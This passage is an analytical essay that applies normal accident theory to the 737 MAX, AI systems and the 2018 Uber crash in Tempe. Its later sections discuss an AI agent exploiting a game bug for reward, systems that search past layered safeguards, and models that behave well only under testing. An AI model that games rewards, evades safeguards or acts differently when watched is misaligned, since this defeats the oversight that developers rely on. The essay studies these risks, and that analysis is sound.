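In December 2011, Boeing contractually agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Teal told the House committee that avoiding such training was a "design objective".

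The aim affected how Boeing described MCAS. According to minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to a "greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to call it an addition to an existing system instead, and an authorized representative agreed. The same year, Boeing's managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed display, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training.

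On 30 March 2016, within hours of approving the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, so the timing alone does not prove that it meant to hide the new version. But the removal left pilots with no means of learning about a system that could move the stabilizer without their command.

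The problem with the warning light began as a mistake, but Boeing's response to it was a choice. The "AOA Disagree" alert was supposed to tell pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which over 80% of the fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft, did not have. Boeing missed the fault in a test in July 2015 and discovered it in August 2017. It then put off the repair until 2020 and prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after discovering the fault, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

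Boeing had concluded that the missing alert was not a safety issue, and the FAA later agreed that safety rules had not required the alert. But KNKT thought its absence mattered, because if the alert had appeared on the flight from Denpasar, the captain would probably have logged it, and the repair instructions for it would have led the engineers in Jakarta to check the sensor.

These documents show both what Boeing wanted and what it got wrong. Boeing wanted an aircraft that airlines could buy without paying for simulator sessions, and it withheld information that threatened this aim. It did not want MCAS to overpower pilots, and its design requirements ruled out any "objectionable interaction" between MCAS and the pilots' flying. But it wrongly assumed that pilots would fully correct the trim after each activation, so it considered 20 activations no worse than one.

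Boeing already had some of the information needed to correct the assumption. At least four authorized representatives knew about the 10-second result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said that the rules did not require it to share the documents. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure" in their work. The value mismatch made the assumption mismatch harder to correct, because the obvious remedy for slow responses was the training that Boeing was trying to avoid.

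Boeing's interests partly matched its customers', since Southwest also stood to save money if its pilots could skip simulator training. The conflict was mainly with the pilots and passengers, who faced the risk and had no part in the contract. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's language is harsh, but the minutes, emails and contract terms it cites are much harder to dismiss.

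### The 135 days before the grounding

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin telling pilots to treat unexpected nose-down trim as a "runaway stabilizer", a known emergency in which the stabilizer moves by itself, and to use the cutout switches. The FAA made this mandatory in a directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash. Neither the bulletin nor the directive mentioned MCAS, which Boeing first described to airlines a few days later.

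In December the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software change. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In the meantime, safety depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and follow the bulletin, although much the same assumption had just proved wrong.

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times. Unlike the crew of Lion Air 610, the Ethiopian pilots used the cutout switches, but by then the stabilizer was out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast. The force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The pilots apparently switched the power back on to use the electric trim, and MCAS activated for the last time, pushing the nose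 down.

China, the European Union and Canada had already stopped MAX flights when the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. If the clock starts with the Lion Air crash, the next disaster came after 132 days. The regulator had the main facts within about 9 days, when it issued its instruction, and took another 126 to ground the fleet:

132 − (0 + 9 + 126) = −3 days

The grounding of the MAX, like the correction to the Patriot software in 1991, came days too late. The Army was trying to deliver its correction as fast as it could, while the FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time but judged that it did not need to.

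### Were the pilots to blame?

The journalist and pilot William Langewiesche put more weight on the airlines, arguing in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2019 that poor airmanship played a large part in both crashes. Lion Air had a weak safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. The Denpasar crew had also shown that pilots could survive the fault.

KNKT accepted much of the criticism of Lion Air. The first officer of flight 610 had struggled with aircraft handling in training and could not perform the first steps for unreliable airspeed from memory. The two pilots communicated badly, and neither declared an emergency. The decision by the captain of the aircraft's previous flight to fly on was "highly unusual", and his incomplete log entry left out the fact about the aircraft that would have been most useful to the next crew. Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight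 610* that the investigators listed nine contributing factors and treated Boeing as the catalyst for the disaster but not its only cause.

The investigators did not accept that better pilots would have made up for the design. KNKT judged that Boeing should not have relied on a memorised procedure, because MAX training did not repeat it and nothing in the cockpit connected it with what the pilots were seeing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, said the Indonesian findings confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had not overseen it properly.

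The argument over the Ethiopian crew's actions lasted longer. In 2022 the US National Transportation Safety Board agreed with Ethiopian investigators that false MCAS commands had caused the crash, but complained that the investigators' final report had neglected the pilots' handling of the trim and engine power. The captain had over 5,500 hours on 737s but only 103 on the MAX, and the first officer had 207 hours on 737s.

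Even if every criticism of the pilots is fair, Boeing's assumption is still hard to defend. An aircraft sold around the world has to be safe with an ordinary crew on a bad day, and Boeing's simulator test had shown that even a test pilot might be too slow. The Denpasar flight is weak evidence that the fault was manageable, because the crew had a third pilot in the cockpit and a captain who knew that an engineer had just replaced the sensor, and they still needed almost four minutes. As at Three Mile Island, the operators made mistakes, but other people had created the conditions for those mistakes.

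Neither crash was a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense. Boeing's own staff had asked about both the single sensor and the repeated activation of MCAS before the aircraft entered service, and ordinary care in answering them could have prevented the accidents. The crashes still had some features of a normal accident, since the false stall warning, the conflicting instruments and MCAS combined in a way that baffled the crews, and the single sensor was tightly coupled to the stabilizer, with no check on its reading in between.

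### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

Boeing first presented the main software changes in March 2019, and described them again that October in its response to the Indonesian report. MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would always be able to overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes reduce the coupling between one bad sensor and the stabilizer, and they give pilots more time because they no longer have to diagnose the fault to keep control.

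The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. It required Boeing to make the AOA Disagree alert work on every aircraft. It also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS to the FAA, and requiring the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots respond. *Unsafe at any AUC* draws lessons for AI from failings that include Boeing's earlier use of a military tanker's record to reassure regulators about MCAS.

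The 2020 law also dealt with confusing alerts. Modern airliners have a central system that sorts warnings and helps pilots decide which to handle first, but the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the MAX because of the expense. The law barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner without such a system after December 2022. Congress later exempted two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were going to miss the deadline. In return, Boeing must add a further check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning, including on MAX aircraft already in service. The timetable for this work starts when the FAA certifies the MAX 10, which it had not done by the beginning of 2026.

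## The argument that AI systems will have normal accidents

Engineers wrote the rules that the software in the Patriot, Knight's order router and the 737 MAX followed, so investigators could read those rules afterwards and find the fault. Developers instead train most current AI systems on examples, and nobody writes down the rules these systems end up following. In February 2018, Maas argued that such systems would be prone to accidents that people could neither foresee nor stop in time. He thought people who judged the danger by accidents with factory robots or misbehaving chatbots would underestimate how often networked AI systems fail and how far the damage spreads.

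With Perrow's own claim added as the last premise, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems are opaque, so operators cannot see how the parts affect one another.
2. Many of them are fast and tightly coupled, so errors spread before anyone can stop them.
3. The people who build and run them have aims besides safety.
4. Competition makes the first three problems worse.
5. Systems that are interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful people are.

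The conclusion that AI systems will have normal accidents depends on premises 1, 2 and 5. Premises 3 and 4 are reasons to expect more accidents of every kind, but an accident that happens because a company put speed before safety is not normal in Perrow's strict sense, since ordinary care could have prevented it. Premise 5 is open to the objections that Hopkins and Leveson raised against Perrow's theory in general.

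### Are AI systems opaque?

Maas cites estimates that programmers make 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code, but that applies to all software. His better reasons are about trained models. Engineers cannot prove how such a model will behave or test it in every situation it will meet. After a failure, they may be unable to tell whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or a deliberate attack. Operators may also learn little from close calls, because nobody knows what a close call looks like with a trained model. Engineers could work out what had nearly happened when the relief valve stuck at Davis-Besse, but a model that almost gives a disastrous answer may leave no evidence of it.

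Machine translation shows how this opacity came about. As Bianchi and colleagues explain, older programs worked in separate steps, such as labelling the parts of speech and then converting the words, and developers could check the result of each step. A modern system has fewer parts but is harder to inspect, because it does everything in one network with no intermediate results to check.

Perrow's idea of complexity concerns hidden interactions between parts, which is not quite the same as opacity. An opaque model has few ways to set off a chain of failures if its answers go only to a person who can check them. If the model is connected to other equipment, its opacity will make faults slower to diagnose.

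An example from the 1970s and 1980s combines the two problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes adaptive controllers, which estimate how a machine responds and adjust themselves to suit. While the machine ran steadily, its behaviour varied too little for the controller to estimate correctly, and the estimates drifted. This latent fault grew over a long quiet period until the machine suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation provided enough variation to correct the estimates, and the machine settled down again. Operators could see no reason why a reliable machine had failed and then recovered.

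AI systems that explain themselves might be less opaque. Williams and Yampolskiy cite a simulated household robot that described its failures in plain language with about 90% accuracy, which helped inexperienced users correct them. But they warn that a misleading explanation is worse than a bare fault signal. In experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been separated, the left hemisphere confidently produced false reasons for what the right had done. An AI system's explanation could be plausible but false in the same way.

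### Are they tightly coupled?

Maas is mainly concerned with systems that trade shares, defend computer networks or fight, and he makes an exception for decisions that human institutions slow down. A program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime may be biased, but it causes harm only once a court acts on its prediction, and that delay leaves time to question the prediction or look for errors across many cases.

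In a paper submitted in September 2022, Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change and saw early signs in voice assistants. Children had used Amazon's Alexa to order toys without their parents realising, because the speech recognition was connected to a credit card. Companies have since connected language models to email, code and live databases, so their judgement no longer holds for many products.

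The proposed remedy is a confirmation step. If a language model were connected to a car's brakes and steering, the user would have to confirm each operation on a screen before it was carried out. This provides slack, but the car may hit something while the driver is responding. Confirmation suits actions that can wait, such as ordering toys.

Asking people to confirm an AI system's actions works only if they read what they are confirming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that a person who must approve every action will usually become a "rubber stamp", or the company using the system will lose business to a less careful competitor.

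Speed also multiplies ordinary mistakes. Suppose a clerk and a model each mishandle one insurance claim in 100. The clerk handles 20 claims an hour and makes a mistake every five hours on average. The model handles 2,000 claims an hour and makes about 20 mistakes an hour. If a supervisor takes three hours to notice the problem, the clerk has probably mishandled one claim at most, and the model about 60.

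Maas doubts that a human "on the loop", who watches a system and can step in, will always be able to act in time. Supervisors also tend to trust the machine, as the Patriot crews did. Maas fears that laws requiring a human supervisor may do little except provide someone to blame, a role that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology describes a similar problem, in which the law requires a person to oversee a system that nobody can meaningfully oversee, so merely operating it may breach that duty.

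Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks need superhuman speed, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep overall control. Three Mile Island is an awkward precedent for this arrangement, because the automatic injection of cooling water worked, but the operators reduced it.

### Do other aims and competition get in the way of safety?

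Premise 3 has the most support from the earlier cases. Maas expects engineers working to a deadline to keep quiet about anomalies that seem trivial, and companies to hide incidents from one another because the details might reveal how their systems work. Operators will often trade safety for performance. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll and three co-authors find similar pressures in the technology industry. They cite testimony by Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on the mental health of teenage girls.

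Maas's second exception is for fields such as health care and transport, where everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has reason to share lessons. The 737 MAX shows that this shared interest does not protect people when someone has a stronger interest in secrecy. Boeing, the airlines and the regulator all wanted to avoid crashes, but Boeing also wanted to avoid simulator training, so it withheld information the others needed.

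Neither exception applies on a battlefield or in a cyberattack. Data are unreliable there, opponents try to deceive or hack each other's systems, and each side gains by reacting faster. The worst outcome Maas fears is a "flash war", in which two sides' systems escalate a conflict the way trading programs drove down prices in 2010.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can erode safety, but consider it an old problem with known solutions. American steamboat and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among companies developing self-driving cars, they note that the cautious Waymo led the market while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close. These companies are too few to establish that safety is usually profitable, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media companies neglected safety with less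 penalty, partly because it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not address the area Maas considers most dangerous.

### Availability and incompleteness

Bianchi and colleagues add two dimensions to Perrow's chart. The first is availability. Few organisations can build a nuclear reactor, but almost anyone can download an AI model and run it. Suppose each deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, and that accidents happen independently. The chance of at least one accident somewhere is:

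400 deployments: 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

20,000 deployments: 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The expected number of accidents grows only in proportion to the number of deployments, so Bianchi and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that availability "exponentiates" it. But accidents in different deployments may not be independent. If thousands of companies use the same model, one latent fault may affect them all on the same day.

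The second dimension is incompleteness. A power plant is supposed to work whenever conditions are normal, whereas developers release AI models that they know are right only part of the time. Bianchi and colleagues cite a 2021 workshop paper by Chan, *Loss of control*, for the point that a model may do harm when real data differ from its training and test data. Such unfamiliar cases act as latent faults, and random testing may not find them. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately searched for conditions that would make a trained system fail, and found failures that would almost never have occurred by chance.

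### What Maas would do about it

Maas calls his remedies "largely speculative". He suggests making systems less tightly coupled or less opaque where possible, and limiting their speed or autonomy outside the settings they were made for. He also suggests that companies share incident reports, and that they use a variety of designs so that one fault could not make every system fail at once. He thinks AI systems allow more room for such changes than nuclear plants do, because they are easier to reconfigure.

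The case for variety has since become stronger. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how a faulty update to a popular security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. But variety also makes slips more likely, as it did with the hospital's intravenous pumps.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose an incident reporting system for AI like those in health care and transport, because many risks of advanced AI depend on the setting and may appear only after release. Such reports can reveal latent faults before they cause a second accident, but they do not speed up the response to the first. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) finds that people detect AI incidents too late and that the capacity to respond exists "on paper only".

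### Scoring an AI deployment

Williams and Yampolskiy turned accident theory into a checklist that a company can complete before an accident happens. Suppose, for example, that a food wholesaler lets an AI model control the cooling in its cold stores and decide which pallets to send out first. The model learned by trial and error in a simulator to use as little electricity as possible. A technician checks the screens from 8 to 9 every morning and can switch any room to an ordinary thermostat.

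The first four measures concern whether people could intervene in time. The scores in the last column are for the wholesaler's cooling.

| Measure | What it records | Scale | Cold stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | How long an output takes to have a significant effect | Rough size, such as seconds or hours | Hours |
| Observability | How well people can see what is happening inside the system | 0 (black box) to 5 | 2 |
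| Human attention | Routine monitoring when nothing seems wrong | Hours a day, or time between checks | 1 hour a day |
| Correctability | How easily an operator can deal with a failure | 0 (impossible) to 5 | 4 |

The assessor then lists everything the model controls and estimates the worst damage that a hostile person could do with each. For the cooling this might be £3 million of spoiled food, and for the order of shipping £50,000 in late deliveries. A second table, adapted from Perrow's chart, gives the risk of a system accident:

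| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Cooling has medium coupling and moderate interactions because the rooms share compressors, so its risk is medium. The order of shipping has low coupling because the warehouse holds spare stock, so its risk is low.

Another table combines the energy in the system with the "knowledge gap", which is how far people's use of a technology has outrun their understanding of it. It estimates how much damage an accident would do and how far from the system the victims might be. If the cooling scores medium on both, the result is moderate damage that could reach bystanders, such as people who eat food that has thawed and refrozen.

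Finally, the method uses the scores to determine precautions. The wholesaler should simplify the system around the model and centralise its control because the accident risk is medium. It also needs an ethics committee because the danger to outsiders is significant, and conventional safeguards and human oversight because the potential damage is high. The model is at level 2 on the method's separate autonomy scale, which runs from 0 to 3, because it learned by trial and error. The wholesaler should therefore take the computer security precautions it would take against a weak human adversary.

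One rule doesn't apply. The method recommends extra monitoring if the time delay is very small and people cannot see the system well or seldom look at it. Here the delay is hours, which sounds safe. But suppose the model turns off the cooling just after the technician leaves at 9 a.m., and the food spoils in 5 hours. The technician next looks 23 hours later, then takes an hour to find the fault and an hour to cool the room:

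5 − (23 + 1 + 1) = −20 hours

The method records the time to harm and people's level of attention, but does not subtract one from the other. The wholesaler might install a temperature alarm because of the rule about high damage, but the scores would not show how quickly someone had to respond to it.

The estimates of damage are also easy to get wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy estimate that a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage in a home. They add in a footnote that a similar robot became tangled in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. They also score HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for its potential to escape control. With hindsight they give it level 2, but an assessor before the story's accident would have given it 0, because its engineers called it perfectly safe.

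The scores are not probabilities of an accident, and they cover one deployment at a time, so they would miss a fault that affected every company using the same model. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the method still has to be tested on real problems. For now it is useful for finding what a company has overlooked, but a low score does not show that a system is safe.

### Whose values, and whose objective?

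The company that deploys an AI model often did not develop it, and the people who use it may work for neither company. In the cold stores, the developer may want to advertise large electricity savings, the wholesaler may care most about spoiled food, and the technician may want fewer alarms at night. These are ordinary value mismatches, and automation can continue them when no one is present. Williams and Yampolskiy mention Wikipedia bots that made conflicting edits because their creators wanted different things.

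A chain of companies also makes it easier to pass on responsibility. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends an unsuitable medicine. People blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the error, although the nurse did not design the chatbot and may lack the information to judge it.

There may be a further mismatch between what all these people want and the model's learned objective. Sometimes developers train a model towards the wrong measure. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a US health-care model for finding patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of how ill each patient was. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their measure introduced it. This was an assumption mismatch,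 since they would presumably have chosen a different measure if they had.

In other cases the model finds an unintended way to score well. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a program trained to maximise its score in a video game. In 2018 it found a bug that let it raise the score without progressing through the game. They also discuss image classifiers, which can learn to rely on patterns that people cannot see. These patterns help identify objects, even in new collections of pictures, but someone can make the classifier give the wrong answer by altering them without visibly changing the picture.

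Williams and Yampolskiy write that the agent's goal is to maximise reward, but this confuses the measure used in training with what the model learns to pursue. A model may have learned to pursue something that only correlated with high reward in training, and the difference may not show until conditions change.

A learned objective can count as a "value" in the same sense as Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training. The test for telling the two kinds of mismatch apart was to imagine that each side learned everything the other knew. If the developers told the game program that they wanted it to finish the game, its behaviour would not change unless they retrained it. Information alone would not remove the mismatch, so by this test it is one of values.

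But people with different values can understand an objection, give reasons, compromise or fear punishment. The game program did none of this, and Williams and Yampolskiy note that such a program does not "know" it is breaking rules. An AI system's objective is also harder to establish than a person's. If a robot vacuum cleaner always stops at the top of a dark staircase, it may have learned to avoid drops or only to avoid dark surfaces. Its owner cannot tell which until it reaches a staircase with a pale carpet.

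A learned objective is therefore a value only in the limited sense that it makes a system favour some outcomes over others and that correcting someone's beliefs does not change it. The term does not imply that the system cares about anything or deserves blame. The remedy is also different. Deciding whose priorities prevail is not enough, because the developers may know exactly what they want and still be unable to train it into the model or check that they have succeeded.

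Williams and Yampolskiy compare this "interpretation problem" to sport and tax law, where people follow the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose. They argue that an AI system has access only to the rules, not to the values behind them. A footballer who wastes time, by contrast, knows what the rules are for. The argument fits language models less well than game-playing programs, because language models are trained on text that contains a great deal about what people mean by their rules. Even so, a language model may explain a rule's purpose well and still act against it.

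### Were the causes already known?

Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster and did not act on them, for social, political or economic reasons. They call it a common misconception that disasters are freak events arising from unforeseeable interactions. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching it in the cold. The earlier cases in this report mostly fit this view, including the memos at Babcock & Wilcox and Boeing's 10-second simulator result. On this view, premise 3 explains more AI accidents than premise 5 does.

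Perrow's point about hindsight applies here too, since investigators search famous disasters for warnings. Knowing about a type of hazard is also different from knowing about a particular fault. Everyone who trains models knows that they fail on unfamiliar data, but a hospital can't use this to work out which patients its model will get wrong. Kroll and colleagues accept Perrow's point that parts that all work correctly can still combine to cause an accident. They disagree with him more about how often ordinary neglect is to blame than about whether such accidents are possible.

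They also deny that AI is too unusual for established safety methods. Large technology companies use "site reliability engineering" to keep complicated, constantly changing services running. A team agrees in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure it will tolerate, and delays new features if failures exceed it. Managers can override the limit, but the companies deliberately make this difficult. The example is encouraging but limited, because these companies already have a reason to prevent outages, which lose them customers. Kroll and colleagues concede that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

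They go further and reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They argue that harm comes from how parts interact in a particular organisation and setting, and that speculation about future systems distracts from harm people suffer now. Training a model to refuse bad requests, or adding a filter, improves one component without making the whole system safe.

That is a good argument against judging safety by a model's test scores alone. But the model's learned objective is still relevant, just as the behaviour of MCAS was relevant even though training and management also mattered. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether existing methods of safety analysis will need to change for systems that learn from examples.

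### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" in a different sense from Perrow. They mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, is a tool that will spread over decades and stay under human control. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous, leaving time to learn from small failures.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which hospitals could not know when they needed a prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the failure to explain why organisations are cautious about complex models. It equally supports Maas's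 argument, because the company's tests missed the fault and the tool reached hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fail-safes, continuous monitoring, actions that people can reverse, and giving each system access only to what it needs for its task. Most of these add slack, so Maas would probably approve of them. The disagreement is about whether companies will use them. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on market forces, with regulation to fill the gaps, and cite the trading halts introduced after the Flash Crash as an example. But nuclear plants, airliners and electronic markets are ordinary technologies in this sense, and they had serious accidents before people improved them.

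They claimed in 2025 that nobody had adopted AI rapidly for consequential tasks. Companies have since given AI agents access that will test this claim. They also allow for exceptions. If a single AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, for example, its misbehaviour could cause a catastrophic loss of data.

### Systems that pursue goals of their own

Another objection is that accident theory does not cover the most serious danger. Perrow's accidents begin with failures that combine by chance, but a system that competently pursues the wrong objective may have no broken part. Narayanan and Kapoor separate misalignment from accidents for a similar reason. In misalignment, the system "works as designed or commanded" but the design or command was wrong. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also treated accidents within organisations and AI systems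 that escape human control as separate sources of catastrophe.

The difference matters for safeguards. Suppose a company has three independent checks, each of which misses 1 dangerous action in 10. A random fault gets past all three once in 1,000 times. A system that tries 1,000 different actions until one works has a much better chance:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A system that searches for a way through layers of defence has an even better chance of succeeding if it can learn from each failed attempt. Layers that are adequate against accidents may therefore be inadequate against such a system. Williams and Yampolskiy accept this in their rules. They rely on accident theory for most AI systems, but they recommend disconnecting the most capable ones from outside networks and strictly controlling how people interact with them.

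Accident theory would still have much to explain in such a case, including why people gave the system its access, chose the measure it trained on, and perhaps ignored an earlier sign of trouble. Systems also differ in how far they search for a way past safeguards. The program that exploited a bug in a video game found a route its designers had not intended, but it was not trying to defeat them. Investigators should ask what the system did when a safeguard blocked it. Ordinary accident theory may be enough if the system stopped, but if it tried another way, they also need the methods of computer security, which assume an opponent.

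Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system with a dangerous objective would be trusted with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it an important task. This argument depends on tests revealing what the system will do later. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on. However, if a model behaves well only when it is being tested, its test results will mislead developers, as the valve lamp misled operators at Three Mile Island.

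## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a month after Maas published his argument about AI accidents, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

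The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was following a fixed 11-mile loop that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

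### The last six seconds

The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. It based this prediction on the object's earlier positions and on a typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it.

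Two features of this design were latent faults. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

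| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Changes to "other", standing still | |
| 4.2 | Changes to vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Keeps "vehicle"; predicts travel along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Changes to bicycle, standing still | |
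| 2.5 | Keeps "bicycle"; predicts travel along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Changes to bicycle, in the car's path; it is too late to steer around her, and a one-second delay begins | |
| About 1.0 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which disengages the software |
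| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The two faults made each other worse. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it lost its record of her movement, so it usually treated her as standing still. When it kept one classification long enough to measure her movement, it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, so it predicted that she would travel along the lane instead of across it. Both predictions put her outside the car's path until she was almost in front of it.

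The designers of Uber's software had not provided for jaywalking, although the company's staff knew that people crossed roads this way. Uber's training course for safety drivers used motorised dummies to imitate jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

### Why the car waited

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or a very abrupt increase in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay was also meant to give the driver time to take over. If the danger remained, the car braked if it could still prevent a collision within the software's braking limits. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to make the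 impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. This worry was reasonable, because software on the 737 MAX acted on a false reading, and a car that brakes suddenly on a clear road may cause a crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of them.

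A deliberate delay adds slack between a doubtful reading and braking. Whether it helps depends on what happens during the delay. The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 gave buyers time to return. The Uber car, however, moved about 19 metres closer to Herzberg with each second of delay. Only the driver could have acted in that time, and the car did not alert her when the delay began. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the investigation, describes the driver as the "primary countermeasure" in such situations.

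Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the crash. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. If the car had started braking at this rate 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have lost roughly:

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph

It was travelling at 43 mph, so it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph.

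### The time margins

The table below measures time from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the software first misclassified Herzberg. The time to act in every row includes the 2.1 seconds that the NTSB calculated the car needed to stop from 44 mph with the brakes fully on. For the software, it also includes the one-second delay. For an attentive driver, it includes one second to react, because Vasquez took about a second to turn the wheel after she looked up.

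| Who responds | Detect (s) | Diagnose (s) | Act (s) | Margin (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with the delay | 0 | 4.4 | 3.1 | −1.9 |
| Software, without the delay | 0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Vasquez | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| An attentive driver | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 | +0.8 |

The attentive driver starts 1.7 seconds late because the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The figures for the software are generous because they assume full braking, which it would not have used. But the stopping time is a strict standard, because braking delays the car's arrival and gives a pedestrian time to walk clear. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, braking from 1.4 seconds before impact was usually enough. With 1.4 seconds instead of 2.1, the software's margin would be −1.2 seconds with the delay and −0.2 without it.

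The software spent most of its time working out what Herzberg was and where she was going. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for jaywalking. This version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation is weaker evidence than a new test would be, because Uber's engineers already knew what the car would encounter.

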